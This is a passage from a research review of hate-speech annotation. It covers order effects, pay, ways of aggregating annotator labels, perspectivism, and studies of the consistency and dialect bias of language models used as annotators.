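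The researchers found no layout that was clearly best and recommend using several. Mixing layouts prevents any one of them from biasing the whole dataset, but the average isn't necessarily closer to the policy the annotators were supposed to apply. Projects that use a single layout should at least publish it with the guidelines.

### Order, fatigue and working conditions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgements also changed with the order in which they saw the items. For example, an insult might seem mild after ten death threats but serious after ten harmless posts. If all annotators see the posts in the same order, they may share the same error, and their agreement score won't reveal it. Giving each person a different random order spreads the error across posts. Nkemelu and colleagues shuffled their posts so that annotators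 wouldn't see several from the same account in a row and label them all alike.

Fatigue is harder to demonstrate. In the last two layouts, Kern's workers answered one question for up to 50 tweets, then the other question for the same tweets. Each label was less common when its question came second. This might be because tired workers say yes less often, but workers who have already labelled a tweet offensive may also apply a stricter standard for hate speech. The researchers suggest fatigue as a possible cause of some of their results but say they haven't tested it.

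The Stormfront annotators could open earlier posts in a conversation when a sentence was unclear, but did so less often as the work went on. De Gibert's team concluded that they were learning to recognise hate speech without the extra context. Tired annotators would also open fewer posts. The cause matters because annotators had needed context for 22.7% of the hateful sentences but only 8% of the others, so skipping it would mostly cause them to miss hate speech. Repeating some first-week sentences in the last week, without telling the annotators, would help to show whether they had become more skilled or just faster.

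Distress can affect labels if people avoid the posts that upset them. The annotators in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* could skip an article for personal reasons, though none did. Annotators should have that option, but researchers need to record when they use it, because they would probably skip the worst posts most often. Someone else can then label the skipped posts.

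There is little evidence on how pay affects labels. The Twitter project paid between $5 and $24 an hour depending on country, education and experience, the Danish students received about $18, and Muhammad and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage. None of these projects varied pay to see whether the labels changed. The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. Payment per post rewards speed, while an hourly wage gives annotators time to reread the guidelines or open the conversation a post came from.

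The threat of losing pay can also affect what annotators tell researchers. The crowdworkers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed mostly followed instructions they disagreed with, largely because clients could refuse to pay them. This helps if the aim is to apply a written policy. But a worker who fears having work rejected has good reason to guess the expected answer when a rule is unclear, and the researchers may then never learn that the rule needs fixing. An "unclear rule" button that workers could use without penalty would make such rules easier to find.

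## How many judgements become one label

After several people label a post, researchers usually combine their answers into one gold label. The method they use can determine which label the post gets.

Suppose five annotators judge the invented post from earlier, "How lovely that immigrants get public housing first. My mum has only waited six years." Three call it harmless, and the other two, who are both immigrants, call it hateful. Four methods of combining these judgements give four different results.

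| Method | Result | Assumption about the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | The two dissenters are mistaken |
| Weighting by reliability | 75% or 1% likely to be hateful, depending on the annotators' records | Someone is mistaken, and their other answers show who |
| Soft label | 40% hateful, 60% harmless | Every answer is equally informative |
| Chosen panel | Hateful if immigrants hold eight of twelve seats, harmless if they hold four | People legitimately differ, so someone must choose whose view counts |

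### Counting and weighting votes

Majority vote works well when mistakes are random. If five annotators each have an 80% chance of being right, independently of one another, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help if most of them share the same misunderstanding.

Majority vote can also make a dataset inconsistent, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Different people label different posts, so the same phrase may be labelled hateful in one post and harmless in another even if every annotator is consistent. A classifier then learns from contradictory examples.

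Dawid and Skene published the classic method for weighting annotators in 1979. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of ways to handle disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain that it assumes each post has one true label, which nobody can observe, and that each annotator has their own error rates. It looks for the error rates that make the observed answers most likely:

probability of the answers to a post = sum over possible true labels of (how common the label is × each annotator's probability of answering as they did)

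The calculation starts with rough labels, such as the majority votes, and uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

Suppose 20% of all posts are hateful, so the odds before anyone votes are 0.25. The three annotators who chose "harmless" usually miss half of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The two immigrants catch 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Then:

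odds that the post is hateful = 0.25 × (0.50 / 0.95)³ × (0.90 / 0.10)² ≈ 2.95

That is a probability of about 75%, so the two outvote the three. But suppose the method estimates instead that the three miss only 20% of hateful posts, and that the two immigrants wrongly flag 40% of harmless ones:

odds that the post is hateful = 0.25 × (0.20 / 0.95)³ × (0.90 / 0.40)² ≈ 0.012

The probability is now about 1%. This second outcome is more likely if most annotators in the project judge such posts as the three do. The method has no true labels to check against, so it rates people who regularly disagree with the others as less reliable. This works well for finding careless workers, but it can also misclassify people who consistently hold a minority view as careless. The method also treats the two immigrants' labels as independent evidence, although similar experiences may have led both to the same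 answer. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 variant called NUTMEG that avoids part of the problem by estimating a separate answer for each demographic group.

A soft label keeps the vote shares. Researchers usually train on it with cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label. If the model gives the post a probability *q* of being hateful, the loss is:

loss = −0.4 × ln(*q*) − 0.6 × ln(1 − *q*)

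| Model's probability of "hateful" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 1.82 |

Because training reduces the loss, the majority label pushes the model towards certainty that the post is harmless, while the soft label pushes it towards a 40% probability that the post is toxic. A platform that removes posts scoring above 50% would leave this one up either way.

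Five votes are also too small a sample to give a precise soft label. If two out of five annotators call a post hateful, the soft label is 40%, but the usual 95% interval for the share among all the people who could have judged it runs from about 5% to 85%.

### Adjusting for strict annotators

For their 2020 Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Kennedy and other researchers at Berkeley asked annotators ten graded questions about each comment, such as how insulting or dehumanising it was. They used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing, to combine the answers.

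In an exam, a Rasch model separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The Berkeley version also allows for strict and lenient markers:

ln(probability of rating *k* / probability of rating *k* − 1) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − height of step *k*

Severity here means how much hostility an annotator has to see before giving a higher rating. A question is "difficult" if only very hateful comments get high ratings on it, as is probably true of a question about genocide. The last term allows the difficulty of moving up one rating to vary along the scale.

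Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1.0, the question a difficulty of 0.5, and the step a height of zero. For an annotator with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of choosing the higher of the two ratings. For an annotator with a severity of 1.5, it is −1.0, and the chance is 27%. The two will often disagree, but the model can account for their difference in severity and still estimate a single score for the comment. Researchers can compare annotators this way only if the annotators rated some of the same comments or are linked through other annotators whose comments overlap with theirs.

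The model discounts the two immigrants' ratings of the housing post if they give high ratings to everything, and treats them as strong evidence if they rarely give high ratings. It can't represent someone who is strict about only one subject, because it assigns each person a single severity. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, for example, people with more racist beliefs gave lower ratings only to the anti-Black posts. A Rasch analysis can flag annotators whose answers fit the model badly, but these may include both careless workers and people with a consistent view of one topic.

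### A separate prediction for each annotator

Davani and colleagues delay the vote until after the model makes its predictions. They used the Gab dataset, in which about three of the 18 annotators judged each post. Their best model has a shared part that learns to represent the text and 18 small output layers, called heads, each of which learns one annotator's labels. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 annotators' labels and takes the majority.

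This model matched the annotators' majority label better than one trained on majority labels, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3, and took only about 9% longer to train. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, which raised precision from 49.5% to 59.0%. Recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, so a platform that mainly wants to avoid missing hate speech might prefer the model trained on majority labels.

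The separate predictions also provide a measure of uncertainty:

uncertainty = share predicted to call the post hateful × share predicted to call it harmless

Uncertainty ranges from 0, when the model predicts that all annotators would agree, to 0.25, when its predictions split evenly. A two-to-three split like the one over the housing post would give 0.24. On the Gab data, uncertainty averaged 0.049 when the model's majority label was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. Davani and colleagues suggest sending uncertain posts to human moderators.

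A model with a separate head for each annotator needs many examples from each one. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, but a crowdworker may label only 20. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) compared ways of predicting individual annotators' labels in the Berkeley data, which has over 2,000 annotators. Separate heads reached an F1 of 0.61, while a model given each annotator's demographic traits reached 0.73.

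They take this as evidence that combinations of traits help explain annotators' views. But nearly all the annotators in the test set had also labelled training posts, so the model may have used the traits to recognise individuals, as in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. The result is stronger evidence against giving a separate head to each annotator who labelled only a few posts than for demographic explanations.

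### Choosing whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the people running a classifier choose whose judgement it follows. They might specify a panel of twelve with six women and six men, or reserve four seats for whichever group a comment is about. The system predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the comment. It then draws 100 random panels that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and uses the median of those averages.

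The researchers trained the system on the Kumar data, in which 17,280 people rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' group memberships had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning how each annotator rates comments.

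Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, mostly from Discord, to see what panels people would choose, and could analyse the panels chosen by 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these panels was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. On average, the panels reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, more often on comments the annotators had disagreed about.

The study doesn't show that the reversed decisions were better, since that depends on whose judgement ought to count. The experiment also changed the model as well as the panel, so some of the 13.6% of decisions might have changed even with a panel that mirrored the original annotators.

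*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses one model to predict which group a text might harm and another to predict how annotators from that group would rate it. For "women should just stay in the kitchen", the system would identify the women among the annotators and predict their ratings. It predicted the average rating by members of the targeted group 22% more accurately than a model that ignored who the annotators were.

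Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group probably know most about the harm a statement would do, since they are the ones it would harm. This is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't make their predicted average the right answer. When Chance and colleagues asked group members about reclaimed slurs, they often disagreed with one another. The system also depends on which traits the dataset records. The Kumar data includes annotators' race, gender and politics but not whether they are immigrants, so the system couldn't find the relevant annotators for the housing post.

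Recording more of annotators' traits creates a privacy problem. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' answers to questions about their internet use and opinions on technology could replace much of the demographic information. A model could also use these answers to guess annotators' race and gender better than chance, so leaving out the demographic questions doesn't guarantee anonymity.

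### Training on disputed posts

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested whether soft labels or separate heads help with posts that annotators disagree on. They used HateXplain, in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The workers disagreed on about half of the posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" votes.

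Most disputes were about whether a post was harmful at all, since at least one worker chose "normal" in 57.4% of them. The other 42.6% were between the two harmful labels. The researchers conclude that disagreement is concentrated there, and the share is higher than the third or so expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels. Posts with an "offensive" majority caused the most disagreement, which is unsurprising because annotators can confuse this middle category with the label on either side.

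The team then trained three versions of BERT and measured how often each one matched the majority label.

| Training method | Agreed posts | Disputed posts | Disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | Average confidence in errors at the hate/offensive line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 64.8% |
| Separate heads | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

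Neither alternative closed the gap, and separate heads widened it. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that no training method can repair such labels, so researchers should change how they collect them, perhaps by replacing the categories with a five-point scale of harm. They didn't test the scale, and it might increase disagreement, since Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that fine-grained ratings vary more than yes-or-no labels.

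A score of 58% also looks less alarming when compared with the annotators' own. When three people split two to one, an annotator picked at random from the three would match the majority label 67% of the time. Another handicap for the separate heads was that the researchers averaged the predictions of 106 of them, which, as they acknowledge, can obscure minority views. Averaging also tends to lower confidence, and the comparison covers only the model's errors, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence had become a better indicator of when it was likely to be wrong.

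Disputed posts can still be useful for training. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) compared ways of using them in 11,021 Turkish tweets, each labelled by three annotators. The table shows macro F1 for classifying tweets as hate or not hate.

| Training tweets | Test: unanimous tweets only | Test: unanimous and clear-majority tweets |
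|---|---|---|
| Unanimous only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Plus those with a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Plus ties, resolved as "not hate" | 90.6 | 82.2 |

Ties were possible because annotators could tick several categories of hate speech, and each tick counted as a vote.

Leaving out every disputed tweet lowered the score on the broader test by about 10 points. This is strong evidence against a common way of cleaning datasets, although the test still treated the majority label as correct. The improvement on unanimous tweets, from 88.0 to 90.6, is less certain, because a slightly different way of counting the votes, which also resolved ties leniently, gave 84.5. When the researchers used four or six categories instead of two, the model trained only on unanimous tweets did best on unanimous tweets.

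These results are compatible with the HateXplain study, because a model can learn something from disputed posts and still classify them much less accurately than the rest.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) measured the effect separately for disputed and unanimous comments. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. The annotators disagreed on 34% of the comments.

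The researchers trained two Arabic language models on each dialect and on all three together, which gave eight comparisons between soft labels and majority labels. Soft labels brought the predicted vote shares closer to the real ones on disputed comments in seven of the eight, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Both results would occur if soft labels simply made the models less certain about every comment. Accuracy in predicting the majority label didn't clearly change.

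None of the models could reliably predict which comments would divide people. The best AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.6 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from 2026, scored between 0.54 and 0.62. This is a problem for the plan to send disputed posts to human moderators. The Gab results were more encouraging, perhaps because most Gab posts are plainly harmless, so many of the undisputed ones are easy to recognise. Bazaid and Zubiaga, by contrast, chose videos on subjects such as marriage and women's work, where even harmless comments resemble sexist ones.

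### Scoring without a gold label

When a model is scored against majority labels, agreeing with a dissenting annotator counts as an error. Researchers who keep the individual answers can use other measures. One is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual vote shares, which for a yes-or-no label is:

distance = 2 × |actual share − predicted share|

The distance between the predicted and actual vote shares, summed over both labels, ranges from 0 to 2. For the housing post, the share of "hateful" votes is 0.4. A model that predicts 0.1 has a distance of 0.6, and one that gives only the label "harmless" has a distance of 0.8. Researchers can also count how many individual answers a model gets wrong. Predicting "harmless" for all five annotators would give an error rate of 40%, although the majority label would be correct.

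The 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest used separate measures for predicting the spread of answers and predicting each annotator's answer. Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, so its rankings can't show which method works best for toxic speech.

The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST, a 2023 contest on sexist tweets with six annotators per tweet. The team that came first on majority labels came 14th to 16th on predicting the distribution of answers. The choice of measure can also make a task look much harder. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the calculation took account of annotators outside the majority.

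These measures have weaknesses too. A model can reduce its average distance by predicting less extreme shares for every post, as the soft-label models may have done, so researchers should report disputed and unanimous posts separately. The "actual" share is also very rough when only three people have voted. Matching the proportions of the annotators' answers isn't evidence that those answers were right.

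### The dispute over perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that datasets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgements rather than merge them into one gold label. Its supporters' main objection to majority vote is that it erases minorities' views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that majority vote discriminates by demographic group and typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective.

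Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group, and five annotators chosen at random judge each post. Members of the group will form a majority on fewer than 1% of posts, so they would almost never decide a label by majority vote, even if they all agreed and everyone else disagreed.

When a majority vote overrides a minority's view, the view that replaces it depends on who the annotators are. Nearly half of the workers who labelled the Founta tweets were in Venezuela, so "Western, white, male" can't describe the majority in every dataset. Majority vote harms a group only where its members judge posts differently from other people, and the evidence for large, general differences between demographic groups is weak. The harm is more likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of post, such as those that attack the group or use its dialect.

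A common reply is that moderation needs one decision, because a platform must either leave a post online or remove it. Most perspectivist methods, including jury learning and separate heads, do end in a single verdict, but they postpone the decision and show who would have objected. The drawback is that somebody now has to choose the panel. Gordon and colleagues warn that a biased choice would produce a biased classifier, and that platforms might use juries to avoid taking a position or accepting blame.

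If a platform enforces a written policy, whether the housing post breaks the rules matters more than how many annotators object to it. The two immigrants' answers still matter if they noticed an insinuation that the others missed, but their explanation should then persuade the others, so their votes don't need extra weight.

Critics also point out that some disagreement is just error. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model that learns every individual label will learn these errors too. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of offensive-language datasets, accepts that for tasks such as grammatical labelling, disagreement is more likely to come from unclear guidelines and adjudication can usually resolve it. But it argues against forcing full agreement on what counts as abuse.

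The share of disagreement that comes from error varies between projects. The Arabic annotators repeated their own labels 93% of the time and got 98% of the clear-cut test comments right, so carelessness can't explain most of their disagreements. The evidence on the HateXplain workers is more ambiguous. Muhumuza and colleagues took pairs of workers who had split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and compared the words each had highlighted to justify their label. In 58% of these pairs, the words both workers highlighted made up more than half of all the words either highlighted. The researchers infer that the workers read the posts in the same way but drew the line between the two labels in different places. That is plausible, but the overlap doesn't rule out carelessness, because a worker who skimmed a post might highlight the same slur as one who read it carefully.

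Neither side has a good reason to discard the individual answers. Researchers who keep them can still take a majority vote, and can later switch to another method without paying for new labels. But no method of combining votes can recover the views of people who were never asked. In the example with a 10% minority and five annotators per post, 59% of posts have no annotator from the minority.

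## Language models that apply the guidelines

General-purpose language models can label posts without first learning from a labelled dataset. A researcher gives the model a prompt containing the guidelines and a post, and the model returns a label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) gave two models the German guidelines their human annotators had read. For each TikTok comment, the models had to answer whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if the model answered yes to both.

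When a language model applies the guidelines, it gets the same instructions for every post, and it doesn't get tired, upset or worried about losing pay. If the policy changes, researchers can relabel the whole dataset cheaply. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have absorbed the same prejudices as human annotators, and identical instructions don't guarantee that the labels depend only on the post.

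### Consistency across repeats and setups

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested consistency on the 3,000 Davidson tweets that had earlier been used to compare screen layouts. They used seven models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Medium 3.5. All 12 setups used the same definitions but differed in whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

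When the researchers repeated a setup, the labels hardly changed, with a median kappa of 0.91. Abercrombie and colleagues asked human annotators to relabel posts after a few weeks and found a kappa of only 0.49, though their study used different posts. The median kappa fell to 0.76 when the same model labelled the tweets under a different setup, and agreement with the human majority was lower still, at 0.54.

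The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the setup. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. Batching raised the share for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them. Among setups where models weren't asked for their confidence, the standard deviation of the share was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 points across the five layouts that people had used. The setups for people and models differed, so this doesn't prove that models are more sensitive to design. It does show that a model can very consistently apply a threshold that the researcher set unintentionally through the design.

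### Changing the definition in the prompt

A consistent model might also ignore the definition and rely on the idea of hate speech it learned in training. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* by having three models label 600 randomly chosen comments under four definitions of hate speech, from the Davidson, Waseem and Hovy, Founta and Stormfront datasets. They also reworded one definition without changing its meaning, because wording alone may change a model's labels. The counts in the last column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

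| Model | Labels changed by a different definition | Labels changed by rewording | Comments labelled as hate speech, by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 2 to 17 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% | 2 to 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% | 4 to 20 |

A change of 3% is substantial here because nearly all the comments were harmless under any definition. Claude Sonnet 5 found five times as much hate speech under one definition as under another. Rewording alone caused nearly half as many changes as a new definition did, so a difference between two sets of labels doesn't always come from the rules.

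Definitions had a much larger effect when the same researchers asked about protests, using texts that included many borderline cases. A different definition changed 40% to 47% of the labels, while rewording changed 6% to 12%. When the definition required at least 50 participants, all three models stopped counting a demonstration by about a dozen people as a protest. A model can evidently apply a rule that conflicts with how it usually labels protests. However, "at least 50 people" is much easier to apply than "intended to be derogatory", and the study didn't measure whether the labels were correct.

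Melis and colleagues measured accuracy, using older and smaller models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL. If a model applied definitions as a careful annotator would, its labels should agree most with those in a dataset when the prompt contains that dataset's own definition. In the first round of tests, this happened in only one of nine combinations of model and dataset, and in later tests a definition written by the researchers did better in that combination too. On HateCheck, a collection of test sentences, Llama 3 had a macro F1 of 84.8 with no definition and 76.7 with HateCheck's own. HateCheck may have been in Llama 3's training data, in which case adding a definition could only reduce the model's accuracy.

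Specific rules helped with the cases they addressed. Mistral wrongly flagged 34.8% of HateCheck's harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and 23.3% when the definition added that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are not hate speech. With that addition, however, it missed more of some kinds of hate speech. Detailed rules raised agreement among people in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but longer definitions did not reliably improve these models' results.

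### Dialect again

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. Although language models had replaced the human annotators, the classifiers still put AAE tweets into classes such as "hate" and "offensive" more often than tweets in standard American English, and had a higher false positive rate on the AAE tweets.

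Telling the language model which dialect a tweet was in made matters worse, although the same information had made human annotators less likely to call AAE tweets offensive in the experiment by Sap and colleagues.

The difference has several possible explanations. Sap's annotators also read an explanatory note about such words, and a dialect label may help little without one. Naming the dialect could strengthen any link the model learned in training between AAE and insults. It might also signal that race is relevant, which would make the model more likely to answer "hate speech". Finally, the wish to avoid looking prejudiced may influence people's answers but not a model's.

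These are conjectures, and Okpala and Cheng's summary of their results doesn't show which is right. One test would be to attach the AAE label to tweets in standard English. If the model flagged those more often too, the harm would come partly from the label itself, and not only from a failure to understand the dialect. Adding the explanatory note to half of the prompts would show whether the model lacked knowledge that the annotators had.

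A higher rate of flags could also partly reflect differences between the tweets. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ruled out differences in content by writing each of 20 messages in both dialects. Of 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 18 labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, by an average of 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled them angry more often, by an average of 15 points. The set of messages is small, and Törnberg produced the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may contain more of these features than ordinary posts do.

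Names had a much weaker effect. Eighteen of the 19 models rated texts about people with typically Black names as more aggressive, but only by about 1 point on average, and the difference was statistically significant for just one model. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) similarly found that dialect features changed models' hate speech labels more often than explicit mentions of the speaker's identity did, and that larger models were more robust.

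Törnberg warns that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with a small human-labelled sample, is unlikely to reveal such bias. If 20 posts in a sample of 200 are in AAE, a 9-point gap means about two extra flagged posts. If the human annotators share the bias, even a very large sample won't reveal it.

The newest OpenAI model in Törnberg's test was GPT-5. The studies of setups and definitions included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 but didn't test dialect. More capable models have come out since.

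### Whose judgements do the models match?

A model could also be biased in that its labels match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. Early studies disagreed about which groups. One found that models agreed most with white and female annotators, another found no such alignment with women in the same dataset, and a third, using different data, found the closest match with Asian Americans.

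*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets. The only demographic difference that appeared in all five was between Black and white annotators. On the POPQUORN comments, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.67 with white annotators' average ratings and at 0.42 with Black annotators'. In the Berkeley data, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.42.

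The number of annotators in each group may explain part of the gap. About nine people rated each POPQUORN comment, and 79% of the annotators were white and 13% Black, so the white average usually came from about seven people and the Black average from about one. An average of seven ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it will usually correlate more strongly with the models' ratings. Comparing individual labels avoids this problem. The models still matched white annotators' labels more often, but gender and ethnicity explained very little of the variation in matches (a pseudo-R² of 0.015).

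The figure rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues adjusted for how much annotators disagreed about a text, how strict each annotator was compared with others, and how close each label was to the average for the annotator's group. They treat these as confounders, meaning other factors that can make a model seem to favour a group. But if Black annotators rate a post as more offensive because they recognise an insult that others miss, adjusting for strictness removes some of the difference that the study is trying to measure.

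*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) added Llama 3.3 70B to the same two models and covered toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The estimated probability that a model would match an annotator was between 46% and 55% for every group, and the favoured group varied by dataset. The best predictor of a match, by far, was how much people disagreed about the text. This is partly arithmetic, because when five annotators split three to two, no label can match more than three of them.

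Brown and colleagues go further than their evidence supports in concluding that under-representing particular groups isn't a substantial concern when models label data. They combined all non-white annotators into one group, which could hide a gap that affects only Black annotators. They also averaged over all texts, while a bias against AAE affects only some of them. The three models all date from 2024.

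*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) found that models told to answer as a member of a certain group did show biases, but that these differed significantly from those of human annotators, so giving a model a persona is not an obvious remedy.

### Human and model labels for TikTok comments

Hakimi and colleagues compared people and models on cost as well as accuracy. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used Llama 3.3 to pick out the 25,974 that mentioned immigration. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, labelled all 25,974, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them.

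The team then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that at least three people had labelled. The table gives the range of macro F1 across the four classifiers.

| Source of training labels | Comments | Labelling cost | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |
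| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | about $73 | 0.724–0.748 |

Three of the four classifiers performed better when trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels than on the crowdworkers' labels, and GPT-5.2's labels cost about a tenth as much. However, the human labels were at a disadvantage because only one person had labelled each of the 3,800 training comments. In the main round, the six workers chose "anti-immigrant" at rates ranging from 16% to 37%, so the human training set mixed several thresholds for that label. Collecting three votes per comment would probably have produced better labels, but it would have tripled the cost.

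The classifiers trained on human labels produced about 2.1 false alarms for every anti-immigrant comment they missed. The ratio was almost the same with GPT-5.2's full set of labels but rose to 3.2 with Qwen3.5's. Classifiers trained on either model's labels were also more often highly confident when they were wrong. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only uncertain posts to human moderators would therefore catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

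The researchers attribute much of GPT-5.2's success to splitting the task into two questions. The model labelled 30.2% of the comments anti-immigrant when the prompt asked for a single judgement, and 21.8% when it asked two questions. For comments about welfare and economic competition, the share fell from 62% to 34%, close to the human rate. But the single-judgement prompt also used a broader definition, which counted opposition to immigration *policies* as anti-immigrant. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the narrower definition, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

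### Scoring a model against disputed labels

This evaluation is partly circular, because researchers turn to models to avoid the bias and inconsistency of human labels, then judge the models by how well they reproduce those labels. If 10 of 100 human labels are wrong, a model that labels every post correctly scores 90%, while a model that reproduces the annotators' labels, mistakes included, scores 100%.

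It can be hard to tell whether the models or the human annotators are wrong, as with the TikTok comments about border control. GPT-5.2 labelled these comments anti-immigrant at a rate 49 percentage points above the human rate, and Qwen3.5 at a rate 55 points above it. Hakimi and colleagues call this over-flagging, and their test counted the difference as the models' error. But the second question in their guidelines lists demands for stricter borders as one way a comment can portray immigrants negatively, while the explanation of when to answer "yes" omits such demands. The models may have followed the question's wording more literally than the crowdworkers did.

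Hakimi and colleagues had an outside expert relabel 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, but on only 72% of those that had divided the crowd. The expert agreed with Qwen3.5 on 76%, and in 26 of the 29 disagreements the model had flagged a comment that the expert considered acceptable. Some of the expert's notes describe a restrictive position on immigration without clear derogation. The expert's judgments support the view that the crowd's narrower reading is more sensible, but not necessarily that it is the one the guidelines state. The researchers also scored the classifiers against soft labels, which gave the same ranking. Soft labels come from the same six people, so they can't reveal a mistake that all six share.

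Some tests do not use human gold labels. Törnberg compared the labels given to two versions of the same message, and Mamaev and colleagues compared the labels given to the same comment under two definitions. However, neither method can establish which label is right.

In the bachelor's thesis *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) worked out the correct labels for 3,634 HateCheck sentences under each of six definitions of hate speech: Bulgarian law, Croatian law, Meta's policy, Reddit's policy and two based on the criteria of Khurana and colleagues. The sentences come with a record of features such as the group each one targets. Bulgaria's definition omits gender, while Croatia's has a catch-all clause for unlisted groups, so the correct label for an attack on women depends on which definition is in the prompt.

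The two models in the thesis, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, generally followed the legal and platform definitions better than the criteria-based ones, although the results varied by model. Both models are small, and short test sentences with a known target are much easier to label than real posts. The method still relies on human judgement, because three annotators first had to agree on what each definition covered. They assumed, for instance, that a definition listing some groups excludes all others. Anyone who disputes that assumption can change it once and relabel every sentence.
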